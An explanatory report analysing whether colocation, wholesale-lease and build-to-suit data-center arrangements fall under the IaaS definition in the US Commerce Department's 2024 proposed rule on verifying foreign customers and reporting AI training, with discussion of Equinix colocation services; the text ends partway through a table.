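# Do colocation, wholesale leasing and build-to-suit data centers count as infrastructure as a service?

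## The 2024 proposal and the ways AI chips are housed

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the supply of processing, storage or network resources on which customers run software of their own choosing, without buying or maintaining the computers themselves. On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), that would require American companies selling IaaS to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have to notify the Department when a foreign customer uses the service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

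Those duties would fall on whoever sells computing. But much AI training runs on chips housed in someone else's building. A data-center operator runs a building with power, cooling and security for computers, but may own no computers itself. An AI developer can install its own chips there and train a model without renting processors from anyone. If the operator counts as an IaaS provider, it would have to identify the developer and, if the developer is foreign, report the training. If it does not count, the proposed rule might not require anyone to do this.

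Trade and government sources differ on whether hosting counts as IaaS. Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, treats it as a separate business, distinguishing operators that merely host their tenants' servers from those that provide GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips behind most AI training) as a service. But in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave "data center providers" as an example of foreign IaaS providers, in a policy statement that Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) quotes. This is weak evidence, because the phrase is an aside in a warning about export controls and the bureau may have had in mind data centers that rent out their own chips. Still, the bureau is the agency behind the proposed rule, so its wording suggests that the broad reading is not just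 a layman's confusion.

### The layers of a training site

To train a large model, a developer spends weeks or months running one calculation across many chips at once. Each chip works on a share of the data or of the model, exchanges results with the others, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers and repeats the process. A site that can support this has five layers, and a different company can control each one.

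The land and the building are at the bottom, along with physical security and routes for fiber-optic cable. Power and cooling come next: a grid connection or on-site generators, transformers, backup supply, and equipment that removes heat from the machines. Landlords in this market commonly price space by the electrical power they can deliver to it, because even a large hall is useless to an AI company without enough power.

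The next layer is the cluster, which is many AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can train one model together. Without the network, each machine would be too small for the job. System administration sits above the hardware and includes installing operating systems, creating user accounts, assigning jobs to machines, applying updates and taking failed hardware out of service. The top layer is the training software, which includes the developer's code and data and the model itself.

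An operator that supplies only the building and its power ordinarily knows who signed the contract and how much electricity the customer draws, but little about what the chips are doing. A company that administers the machines can see accounts and jobs, and may be able to tell a months-long training run from a thousand small tasks. The developer knows what it is training. These differences matter for any duty to report, because whoever reports must have the facts.

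In the preamble to the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes IaaS as a way to run software and store data on rented servers without bearing the direct cost of maintaining and operating them. That description fits a company that rents out chips but is awkward for one that rents out floor space and electricity, because the latter's customers own the servers and pay to maintain them. However, the preamble is only explanatory, and the rule's binding definition would govern.

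### Who owns and runs what

The industry has several names for the ways companies divide these layers between them. The table shows the usual form of each arrangement, though contracts vary.

| Arrangement | What the customer gets | Who owns the building | Who owns the chips | Who administers the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud rental | Use of computers over a network, from a slice of one machine to bare metal (a whole physical server for one customer) or a full cluster | The cloud company or its landlord | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company maintains the hardware; the customer controls its own software and, on bare metal, usually the operating system |
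| Colocation | Space, power and cooling in a shared data center | The data-center operator | The customer | The customer, sometimes with help from the operator's staff |
| Wholesale lease | A long lease of a whole data hall or building | The data-center operator | The tenant | The tenant |
| Powered shell | A leased building with a power supply and network routes, but no interior fit-out or computers | The landlord | The tenant | The tenant |
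| Build-to-suit | A data center that a property company designs and builds for one named tenant | The property company, unless the tenant buys it | The tenant | The tenant |
| Self-owned campus | Nothing from an outside operator | The company that trains there | The same company | The same company |

In the four middle rows, the customer owns and administers the chips. The rows differ in whether the customer shares the building, how much of the interior it has to finish, and whether anyone designed the building around its needs. The tenant of a powered shell installs its own cooling and internal power distribution, so the landlord supplies only the bottom layer and part of the one above. A build-to-suit landlord may do far more, even planning the electrical system around a particular cluster, but like the landlord of a powered shell, it owns none of the chips.

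Colocation is the best documented of the four. In Network World's *How to shop for a colocation provider* (2021), the customer buys, owns and manages the computing, storage and network equipment, while the host handles heating, cooling, lighting and physical security. Network World contrasts this with the data centers of Google and Amazon's cloud business. Colocation customers have a right to go in and touch their machines, whereas the big cloud companies do not want outsiders on the floor. Physical access is a practical test for telling the two businesses apart, though a legal definition need not use it.

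The label on a contract is a less reliable guide. TechTarget's *Guide to colocation and how to choose a provider* describes a basic service of space, power, cooling, physical security and a telecommunications connection, to which customers bring their own equipment and personnel. It also describes "managed colocation", in which the provider runs a fully equipped data center and rents out virtual machines (software-defined computers that share a physical one). This is effectively cloud rental, so a company could call itself a colocation provider and plainly sell IaaS.

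Many colocation providers sell "remote hands", a service in which their technicians work on a customer's equipment at the customer's request. According to TechTarget, the tasks include moving cables, changing equipment configurations, cycling power, rebooting, and installing or removing machines. The customer still owns the chips and decides what happens to them, but the operator's staff do some of the work that the table assigns to the customer.

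A single data center can involve several of these arrangements at once. Perkins Coie's *Types Of Data Center Customers* (2025) describes the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) as both the biggest operators of data centers and the customers that need the most infrastructure. Suppose a hyperscaler takes a wholesale lease, fills the hall with chips and rents the cluster to an AI developer. The hyperscaler is then an IaaS provider to the developer, while the landlord has a contract only with the hyperscaler. Classifying the arrangements in a building therefore requires knowing what each company supplies, and to whom. If the chips are leased, the chain also includes a chip lessor, which owns them but whose staff may never enter the building.

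### What Commerce proposed

Two presidents asked for the proposed rule, for different reasons. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to address hacking by foreign attackers who rented American servers, used them to steal data or spy, and moved to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not track their customers' identities, so American investigators could obtain little by legal process. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identities of foreign persons who open or hold accounts with them.

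Commerce first asked for public comment in September 2021 and received twenty-one comments. Commenters disagreed about how broadly to define "IaaS provider." Many wanted the broadest possible definition, to catch as much malicious activity as possible. Others wanted a narrow one that would exclude companies selling only the layers above IaaS, which are platform as a service (tools for building applications) and software as a service (finished applications). The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the dispute includes no disagreement about the layers below IaaS, where data center landlords operate. This is not surprising, since the concern was hackers, who have little reason to lease a building when they need a server for only a couple of weeks.

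President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, added a concern about AI. Very large computing systems were by then available as a service, and hostile foreign actors might use them to train models that could assist or automate their attacks. Commerce combined the instructions from this order and the earlier one in a single proposal. Training at that scale requires a great deal of hardware in one place for a long time, and leasing a building for it is common. The proposal therefore applied the term "infrastructure as a service", which came from a debate about hackers' accounts, to a setting where the ownership of buildings matters much more.

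The first duty is the customer identification program, a written procedure for collecting customers' details and verifying the identities of those who are foreign. Order 13984 called for minimum standards covering the documents a provider may rely on, the records it must keep securely, and the limits on third parties' access to those records. The program would have been a real change for many providers. Commenters had told Commerce that the industry collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though it normally collected an email address and a payment method.

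The order also called for rules on verifying any foreign person who acts as a "lessee or sub-lessee". Those words refer to people who lease IaaS products or services, so they do not on their own cover the tenants of a building.

A provider could apply for exemption from the identification program by showing the Secretary that its security program follows best practices for deterring abuse. Commerce also proposed procedures for what the order calls "special measures". After an investigation, the Secretary could order providers to refuse or restrict accounts, either for people in a foreign jurisdiction where misuse of American IaaS is widespread or for a particular foreign person with a pattern of misuse.

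Under § 7.308 of the proposed rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security describes it, a provider would have to notify Commerce when it learns of a past or planned transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The provider would have to report such a transaction even if it did not know that training had taken place. Under Order 14110, the report must at least identify the foreign person and disclose the existence of the training run. The Secretary would set the technical conditions that determine which models are large or capable enough to qualify, and would revise them as the technology changes. Commerce intended that determination to be a binding interpretation, so providers would not have to judge for themselves whether a model might be useful to hackers.

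The remaining duties concern foreign resellers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as foreign persons who have an account with a US IaaS provider and pass on all or part of the service to someone else. The provider would have to make sure that its foreign resellers verify their own foreign customers. It would also have to collect from the resellers reports of foreign training runs on the resold service, send those reports to Commerce, and cut off any reseller that refused to supply them. These duties cover middlemen who resell computing, so a foreign company that subleases a data hall would be covered only if the hall itself counts as IaaS.

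### Present status

None of these duties is in force. A proposed rule is not binding, and both executive orders instructed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations without directly requiring providers to verify or report anything. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce has not issued a final rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on an unofficial tracking site, shows no effective date and no final rule paired with the proposal. This is weak evidence on its own, because the entry is undated and the site had not loaded the proposal's text, but what happened to the two orders makes it plausible.

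President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A later order, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces, directed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's AI policy, as appropriate and consistent with law. The training reports and the new verification duty for foreign resellers both came from Order 14110, so the instruction behind them is no longer in force.

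Order 13984 appears to still be in force. In March 2026 the President extended for another year the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which was first declared in 2015 and covers both orders. The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists Order 13984 among the steps taken to address that emergency and marks only Order 14110 as revoked. Such a notice is not a full history of amendments, but since it marks one revocation, it would presumably have marked a second.

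Commerce could still finish the proposal's customer identification program and special measures under Order 13984, but it would probably need a new order from the President or some other legal basis to require reports of foreign AI training. The emergency that would support such an order continues, so the obstacle is more policy than legal power.

It is unclear whether Commerce plans to finish even the surviving half. Federal agencies announce such plans in the Unified Agenda, where the proposed rule's tracking number is RIN 0694-AJ35. According to LeadingAge's *federal register publication of the 2026 unified regulatory agenda* (2026), the latest edition went online on 3 July 2026 and covers the actions that agencies expect to take over the following twelve months. Because the agenda only lists what agencies intend to do, an entry could not put the duties into force, and the lack of one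 would not withdraw the proposal.

A separate Commerce rule, already in force, uses similar vocabulary and is easy to confuse with the 2024 proposal. It is part of export control, the body of law that governs where American technology may go. Commerce had previously advised that a company selling computing capacity fell outside those controls because it ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the new rule a significant exception to it. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with 90 days for certain existing arrangements to obtain a license, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

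The new rule requires a license when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip capability, counted across linked sites. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or certain other countries. Access through an intermediary also counts. Suppliers should also keep records of the foreign data center's customer checks, including those on ownership.

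WilmerHale notes that the obligations apply to companies that possess the chips after export, such as data-center operators, as well as to the companies that sell them. Some operators abroad therefore now have reason to ask who is using the machines in their buildings. The November rule does not bring back the customer identification program or the training reports, and it mainly affects data centers outside the United States. Its central test is how much chip power reaches which companies. An operator that showed it does not sell IaaS would have a complete defense under the proposed rule, but that alone would not exempt it from the November rule.

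## What the proposed definition says

The duties in the proposed rule depend on the term "IaaS product", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines in § 7.301. A provider is a company that offers IaaS products. A customer is a person or organization that contracts with a provider for an account, which is a formal business relationship for supplying those products. A landlord's tenant is therefore a "customer" only if the landlord is selling an IaaS product.

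The definition does not mention colocation, leases of buildings, power or cooling, so the answer has to come from the words that Commerce did use. The government's use of the word "colocation" elsewhere does not show that Commerce left landlords out deliberately. *Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security* (2024), a government notice, includes colocation in the total capacity of the country's data centers, but it came out seven months after the proposed rule and had a different purpose.

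### The conditions in the text

An IaaS product must be "offered to a consumer", and free or trial offerings count. The proposed rule does not define "consumer", but the word must include companies, because the related definition of "customer" covers corporations, partnerships and joint ventures. An AI developer that rents ten thousand chips is therefore a consumer. The text does not require an offer to the general public, so a contract negotiated with a single buyer seems to be enough. But "offered" implies two parties, and a company that runs its own chips for its own use is not offering them to anyone.

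The product must also provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". Because of the "or", any one of these is enough. A company that sells only storage or only network capacity meets this condition.

"Other fundamental computing resources" is the vaguest phrase in the definition. Someone who wanted to include landlords would probably start there, arguing that electricity is fundamental to computing because no computer works without it. But courts usually read a catch-all phrase at the end of a list as covering things of the same kind as the items before it. Processing, storage and networks are all things that computers do for a user, and memory would fit that list easily. Electricity and cold air fit less well because computers consume them.

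A company can provide these resources without owning the machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats American resellers of IaaS as providers, and a reseller may own no computers. A company that leases chips from their owner and rents them to a developer is therefore providing processing.

The remaining condition is that the product must be one "with which" the consumer can deploy and run software "that is not predefined", including operating systems and applications. The words "with which" mean that running its own software counts only if the consumer does so using what the provider supplies.

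The phrase "not predefined" appears to separate IaaS from the layers of cloud service above it, and BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, reads it that way. Buyers of a finished application, or of a platform for building applications, use software that the seller has already chosen, so BSA concludes that the definition excludes both. It still asked Commerce to write the exclusion into the rule, partly because sellers often bundle platform services with computing resources that they control. This problem does not arise when a developer trains AI on rented chips, because the developer loads its own training code.

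The definition also covers both "managed" products, where the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, and "unmanaged" ones, where it only has to keep the product available. It includes both "virtualized" products (virtual machines) and "dedicated" ones (bare metal).

Under the proposed definition, a company that rents out whole servers is not exempt just because it never touches the software on them. The definition also does not limit the number of machines, so a cluster of bare-metal servers counts as IaaS just as a single server does.

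A landlord does not become an "unmanaged" IaaS provider just by promising to keep the power on, although it resembles a provider whose only job is to keep the product available. The sentence describes varieties of a product that already meets the conditions, so what the provider keeps available must still be a computing resource.

### What Commerce kept from an older definition

In the preamble, Commerce credits the definition to Executive Order 13984. Much of the wording is older and closely matches *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. Both definitions list processing, storage and networks in that order, then "other fundamental computing resources", then the consumer's ability to "deploy and run" software. The order's drafters almost certainly started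 from the NIST text, but they changed it in several places.

| Element | Mell and Grance | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the consumer gets | The capability to "provision" resources | A product or service that "provides" resources |
| Resources | Processing, storage, networks "and" other fundamental computing resources | The same list, with "or" |
| Software | "Arbitrary" software | Software "that is not predefined" |
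| What the consumer does not control | "The underlying cloud infrastructure" | "Most of the underlying hardware" |
| Exceptions to that | None | Possible, because of the word "typically" |
| What the consumer controls | Operating systems, storage, applications and possibly some network components | Operating systems, storage and applications |
| General characteristics of cloud computing | Five | None |
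| Free trials; managed, unmanaged, virtualized and dedicated products | Not listed | All included |

The largest change is the loss of the five characteristics. For Mell and Grance, IaaS is one form of cloud computing, and all cloud computing has these features:

- Customers can obtain computing automatically, without dealing with the provider's staff.
- They reach it over a network, from ordinary devices such as laptops and phones.
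- The provider serves many customers from a common pool of machines and reassigns capacity as demand changes.
- Customers can expand or shrink their use quickly.
- The system meters what they use.

The NIST definition of IaaS refers to these features through the phrase "cloud infrastructure", which a footnote defines as the hardware and software that make the five characteristics possible. The proposed rule replaces that phrase with "hardware", which removes the reference to the five characteristics.

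This matters for AI training. Suppose a developer negotiates for months and then signs a three-year contract for the exclusive use of a fixed set of ten thousand chips. The developer could argue that this is not cloud computing in the NIST sense, because it is neither on demand nor elastic, and the provider does not pool the chips among customers. That argument is open to dispute, since NIST also recognizes a "private cloud" that serves a single organization. Under the proposed rule, the argument fails because the developer has the whole computing capacity of physical machines and can run its own software on them, which is all the text requires.

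The proposed rule also removes an argument that landlords could make under the NIST definition. A ten-year lease of a building is far from on-demand service, and that alone might have put it outside the NIST definition. Under the proposed rule, a landlord that wants to avoid being covered has to argue that it does not provide computing resources.

The older text gives that argument some support. In the same footnote, Mell and Grance describe the physical layer of a cloud as the hardware needed to support its services, which typically includes servers, storage and network components. They do not mention buildings, generators or cooling equipment. The word "typically" leaves the list open, so the omission is not conclusive, but it suggests that Mell and Grance were thinking of machines and what machines do when they coined "fundamental computing resources".

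The borrowed wording is unclear in borderline cases partly because it was not written to impose duties. The document it comes from describes its categories as a simple taxonomy for comparing cloud services, and says they are not meant to constrain any way of doing business. A planner comparing two services can tolerate a doubtful case, but a company needs to know whether the definition covers it, because it could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, the figure that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) takes from the proposal.

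### Hardware control describes the usual case

After the conditions, the definition adds that the consumer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware". The word "typically" suggests that this describes the usual case and is not another condition. If it were a condition, colocation would fall outside the definition, because colocation customers own and control their machines.

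The text does not support that reading. The conditions are all in the first sentence and concern what the product must do. The separate sentence about hardware describes how IaaS usually works. "Typically" allows for products that work differently, and "most of" allows for customers who control some of the hardware even in the usual case.

The comparison with NIST strengthens this point because both qualifications were added to Mell and Grance's sentence, which said that the consumer "does not manage or control the underlying cloud infrastructure". The additions seem to date from Order 13984, since Commerce says that it adopted the order's definition. A summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Regulation of IaaS Providers* (October 2021), already describes IaaS companies as "typically" using hardware that consumers do not manage or control.

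In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security comes closer to making control a test. It explains that the definition includes every service in which the consumer does not manage or control the hardware but contracts with a third party for access to it. This explanation does not exclude other services, such as those in which the consumer manages or controls the hardware.

A landlord could reply that this reading is too literal. Commerce contrasts controlling hardware with contracting for access to it, which suggests that it thought of them as alternatives, and a customer with its own machines has no need to buy access to someone else's. That inference is reasonable, and a court might give it some weight. But it bears on whether the operator provides computing resources, and is not a reason to read "typically" as "always".

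Control is best treated as evidence of who supplies the machines. If the customer has full control of them, the customer probably owns them and the operator is not supplying them. But if an operator rented out computers and gave the customer unusually broad control over them, the rental would still be IaaS.

Taken literally, the preamble's sentence is also too broad, because it omits the binding text's condition about software. Without that condition, almost any online service would qualify. People who use web-based email, for example, do not control the servers it runs on, but have an agreement with a company that does. This mismatch with the binding text caused much of the dispute that followed.

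### The preamble's examples

Commerce gives three examples of services the definition covers: content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's material on servers near its readers; proxy services, which relay a user's traffic through another computer; and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a machine. Its example of an excluded service is domain name registration, in which a customer reserves a web address.

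The Bureau of Industry and Security says it excludes registration because the registrar "does not provide any processing, storage, network, or other fundamental computing resource". Commerce does not explain anywhere else why a business that deals with internet infrastructure is not an IaaS provider, so this is the closest the preamble comes to guidance for data-center operators.

Domain registrars use computers, and their customers' websites could not have addresses without them, but neither fact makes them providers. The test is whether the customer receives computing from the company. By the same reasoning, a landlord whose product is space and electricity would not be a provider just because its customers' computers depend on it. However, a building is more closely tied to the computers than a registered name is, so Commerce might not extend the reasoning that far.

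The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include cloud providers, web hosts, domain registrars and data centers, objected that the three inclusions contradict the text. A customer of a content delivery network can choose which material the network copies, but cannot install an operating system or run a program on its servers. If a "proxy service" includes a virtual private network (an encrypted connection that hides a user's traffic from others), the user can only choose among settings the company has already defined, such as the location of the server. Neither service seems to let customers run software that is not predefined.

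The coalition added that if storing and transmitting a customer's material were enough, every email, messaging and cloud storage service would be IaaS. It said part of the problem was that the proposed rule didn't define "software" or "predefined". NIST's security guidance defines software as programs "and associated data", so someone reading that definition broadly might count nearly anything a customer uploads as software.

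The coalition quotes 2022 comments in which the Motion Picture Association applied the definition broadly, to web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. The coalition warned that under this reading, someone starting a blog would have to go through a customer identification program. Even this broad list, as the coalition reports it, adds only more kinds of online service. It does not include landlords or others who supply the layers below the hardware.

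The coalition has the better argument about content delivery networks, based on the definition's text. Copying files to many locations does not meet the software condition, although a network that let customers run their own code on its servers would be different. The coalition is less convincing in saying that Commerce offered no analysis for separating domain name registration from resolution, which work together to get a user to a website. Commerce did explain that a registrar supplies no computing resource. A resolution service does have servers, which it uses to answer queries.

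The main weakness of Commerce's explanation is that it covers only the condition about resources. Commerce does not explain how a customer runs its own software on a resolution service. In all four examples, Commerce seems to have asked only whether the company supplies computing. A landlord should therefore expect Commerce to ask that question first, and a landlord that does supply some computing should not rely on the software condition for protection.

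The coalition also pointed out that registrars might be covered despite the exclusion. They resell the services of registries, the organizations that maintain the master lists of names, and often bundle resolution with registration, so a registrar could become an IaaS provider as a reseller. The same could happen to any business that sells an excluded product together with a covered one, which is a reason to classify products rather than companies.

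Other objections to breadth had little to do with hosting. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) objects that the three inclusions would have Commerce regulating the transmission of information, although the underlying statute restricts such regulation. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, criticized the AI terms. It argued that the definition of "training" has no minimum size and might include fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It also objected to requiring a report whenever a foreign person's use of a service "could result" in training a covered model, because almost any purchase of computing could.

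### How many companies the definition covers

The number of companies the definition would cover is also uncertain. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the proposed rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure is a core group of IaaS providers operating in the United States, assuming they have no domestic resellers. To reach the upper figure, the agency added all 1,812 companies that the Census Bureau counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020.

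Commerce admitted that most of those resellers probably do not sell IaaS, and that it had no data on how many do. In its analysis of the effects on small businesses, it rounded the number of resellers to about 1,800 and described the IaaS market as dominated by four large providers. The uncertainty about how many resellers sell IaaS also affects the estimated cost of compliance, which ranges from $270,672 to $171.7 million.

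The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called Commerce's lower estimate of 25 implausibly small for such a broad definition. It also thought Commerce had based its upper estimate on the wrong industry. It preferred the Census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which had more than 17,000 entities in 2021.

The coalition's figure is useful as a criticism but is probably too high as a count of IaaS providers. The category includes data processing companies, and a company that processes payroll for its clients does not necessarily let them run programs on its servers. None of the three numbers is a count of data-center operators. Commerce's not trying to count landlords is only weak evidence that it thought they were not covered, because an estimate as low as 25 must also have missed many small companies that rent out servers, which the text clearly covers.

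Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, proposed using Census industry codes, alongside a company's size, products and level of risk, to decide how heavy its obligations should be. This would make it easier for companies to find out which obligations they have. But it would work poorly for mixed businesses, because an industry code describes a company's main activity, whereas the definition of IaaS applies to each product. A company that mainly leases building space but also rents out a few servers would be classified as a landlord, even though it offers an IaaS product.

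### Colocation in the public comments

No known comment in the public docket addresses colocation. CCIA's filing never mentions it. In discussing the proposal's definitions, BSA focused on software and platforms, SIIA on AI models and training, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition on online services such as content delivery. Voci was more concerned with costs and exemptions.

Two remarks come close to the subject. SIIA warned that foreign customers unwilling to reveal confidential information might move their work to foreign providers or to computers on their own premises. It did not mention the option in between, putting their own computers in someone else's data center. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition assumed that a "direct provider" of IaaS is a company that owns and operates "the facilities and equipment" for processing, storage and networks. A landlord owns facilities but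 no computing equipment, so it would fit only half of that description. However, the coalition was discussing resellers and probably did not have landlords in mind.

The coalition's silence on this question is a little surprising, since its members include data centers and it criticized the definition at length. Perhaps landlords read the definition and did not think it covered them, or ignored a proposal widely described as a rule for cloud companies. Other commenters may have raised the question, so the lack of a known comment is weak evidence of what the industry thought, and it does not settle what the text means.

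### American products and American providers

The customer identification duties apply only to US IaaS providers of US IaaS products, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines the two terms differently. A US IaaS product is one that a US person owns or that someone operates within the United States. A US IaaS provider is a US person that offers any IaaS product. US persons include US citizens, lawful permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States.

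Both definitions clearly cover an American company that rents out chips in Virginia. They also cover an American company that rents out its own chips through a branch in Ireland, because the definition of a US person expressly includes foreign branches, which are legally part of the company.

A subsidiary is a separate company, and Commerce treats it differently. Several commenters had argued that covering foreign subsidiaries would exceed Order 13984, and Commerce agreed in the preamble that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider is not a US provider. Section 7.301 does not repeat this, but it mostly produces the same result, since a company formed under Irish law, for example, is not an organization formed under American law. The exclusion might not cover everything the subsidiary does, though. If it resold computing obtained through an account with its American parent, it would look like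 a foreign reseller, and the parent would have duties concerning it.

The reverse case is less clear. Suppose a foreign cloud company installs its own chips in a Virginia data center and rents them out. The product is American because the company operates it within the United States. Whether the company is an American provider depends on whether it is "located" in the United States, and the proposed rule does not specify whether having machines in a rented hall is enough. If it is not enough, and the landlord is not an IaaS provider, an American product could be sold in Virginia with no American provider responsible for it.

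### Four questions for classifying an arrangement

The definition can be reduced to four questions about any arrangement for housing AI chips:

1. Does the operator supply computing hardware? The text refers to processing, storage, networks and other computing resources, but when a customer wants to train a model, those resources come from machines. The operator may own the machines, lease them or resell someone else's capacity. What matters is whether the customer gets the use of them from the operator.
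2. Can the customer run its own software on what the operator supplies? If the customer brings its own machines, the software it runs on them does not count, because the definition requires the customer to run software with the provider's product.
3. Who controls the hardware? This covers who can install, configure, repair and remove it. The answer is evidence about who is supplying the hardware and is most useful when a contract is unclear, but the word "typically" prevents it from deciding the matter alone.
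4. Is the customer distinct from the provider? The definition requires an offer to a consumer, and an account requires a business relationship. A company training on its own machines has neither.

An arrangement is IaaS if the operator supplies hardware, the customer can run its own software on it, and the operator and customer are distinct. Renting a bare-metal cluster from a cloud company clearly meets the definition. A campus that a company owns and uses itself does not, however many chips it contains, because there is no separate customer. Where several companies share a site, the criteria apply to each contract separately.

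## Colocation of chips the customer owns

In colocation, an AI developer buys its own chips and pays a data-center operator to house them. For example, Equinix, an American company with 280 data centers in 36 countries, sells ordinary colocation along with several products that come close to cloud computing.

### What the contract supplies

Customers typically pay for space and power under fixed-length contracts, according to Equinix's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). A customer can take a private cage with steel mesh walls and a locking door, or a lockable cabinet, usually in a shared cage. Equinix sizes a private cage by how much power the customer has bought and how many cabinets the customer plans to install. With AI chips, power is likely to run out before space does. Equinix warns investors that equipment with high power density may prevent it from filling the space in its older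 buildings.

The cage comes with a panel for connecting cables and a frame to carry them, but no computers. Equinix's *Glossary* defines a cage as a secure area where customers install cabinets and power circuits, and a cabinet as the enclosure that houses their servers. The customer keeps a list of the employees and outside vendors who may enter, and can order dedicated cameras and hand scanners. Through Equinix's monitoring software, the customer can see live readings of conditions in its part of the building.

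Equinix cools the room and sets some rules for what goes in it. Its *Colo Customer Install Guidelines* discourage open cabinets for running equipment because they contain air poorly. Equinix may also require a customer to remove equipment that is unsafe or unreasonably interferes with other customers.

The operator also sells customers connections to other companies. The simplest is a cross connect, a cable between two customers in the same data center. Equinix runs the cable to a handover point at the customer's cage or rack, and the customer takes over from there. Equinix's customers include telecommunications carriers and cloud companies, so a developer may use a cross connect to reach the internet or data it keeps in a cloud.

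Equinix's remote hands service, Smart Hands, focuses on small and medium-sized jobs, according to the company's *Smart Hands FAQs*. Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* also lists an option, still being tested, in which the customer supplies a laptop for the cage and a technician performs specific tasks on it during a video call. Flexential's *Remote Hands* describes a similar service whose technicians also escort customers' vendors.

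Some descriptions of colocation may include rented servers. INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include data-center operators, told the government in 2024 that companies using colocation can rent "equipment, space, and bandwidth" from the data center's owner. "Equipment" might mean racks or servers. The arguments below concern only chips that the customer owns.

### The argument for exclusion

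The argument that colocation is not IaaS has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An IaaS product must provide computing resources with which the customer can run its own software.
2. The operator provides space, power, cooling and security, but no processors or storage.
3. The customer owns and controls the machines that run its software.
4. The customer therefore runs its software with its own property, and the operator's product is not IaaS.

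The definition's wording supports the claim that space and power are not computing resources. The Bureau of Industry and Security says virtualized products split "the computing resources of a physical machine" among virtual computers, while dedicated products provide all of a machine's resources to one person. Both descriptions treat computing resources as something a machine has, so a cage with no machine in it provides none.

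The customer does not fully control its hardware. Equinix can order unsafe equipment out, and its technicians sometimes handle the machines. But the right to remove unsafe equipment does not let Equinix decide what the machines compute, and the technicians handle them on the customer's behalf. Control is also only one piece of evidence, because the definition includes the word "typically". It matters more that the customer did not get the chips from the operator.

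The preamble supports the same conclusion. It refers to "servers offered for rent or lease", and a colocation operator offers none. Commerce excluded domain name registrars because they provide no computing resource, and that reason also fits the operator. The reason concerns what the company provides, not how heavily the customer depends on it, so it applies even though a training run consumes the operator's power every second while a registered name mostly sits in a database.

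The proposed rule comes closest to addressing colocation in an example in § 7.308, the section on training reports. Corporation A, an American company, agrees to train a large model for Corporation B, a foreign company, on "computing infrastructure co-located in a facility owned by Corporation C". Commerce says that Corporation A must report the training run, but gives Corporation C no duty.

The example is fairly good evidence that colocation is excluded. If owning the facility made Corporation C an IaaS provider, it might also have to report, because the reporting duty extends to transactions "for, or on behalf of" foreign persons. The example would be the natural place to say so. Commerce evidently knew that training can take place in a building someone else owns, and still focused on the company doing the training.

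However, the example has two weaknesses. First, Corporation A sells a finished training job, which is not obviously IaaS, since Corporation B may never run any software of its own. Section 7.308 applies only to IaaS providers, yet Commerce gives Corporation A a duty, so Commerce may not have checked the example closely against the definition. Second, the example includes an American company that can report the training. Commerce does not address the case where Corporation B buys its own chips, puts them in Corporation C's building and trains the model itself. There would then be no Corporation A, so either Corporation C would report the training or no one would.

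### The argument for inclusion

One could argue that colocation counts as infrastructure as a service because the definition lists networks as a resource, alongside processing and storage, and colocation operators sell a lot of network connections. Equinix had 437,700 cross connects and 69,500 virtual connections at the end of 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Equinix Tops 500,000 Interconnections, Raises 2026 Outlook*. A customer that buys a cage and a cross connect is therefore getting something that the definition names.

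But the customer must also be able to run its own software with what it gets. Some of Equinix's connection services come closer to allowing this than others.

| Service | What Equinix supplies | What the customer can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross connect | A cable to another customer in the same data center | Send and receive data |
| Fiber Connect | Dark fiber (a line without transmitting equipment) between data centers | Send and receive data, using transmitting equipment at each end |
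| Internet Access | A managed connection to the internet | Send and receive data |
| Fabric | Virtual connections to clouds, carriers and other companies, on demand | Choose what to connect to |
| Fabric Cloud Router | Routing between different clouds | Choose which clouds to link |
| Network Edge | Virtual network devices from several vendors, running on Equinix's platform | Choose a device, configure it and, in some cases, supply its own license |

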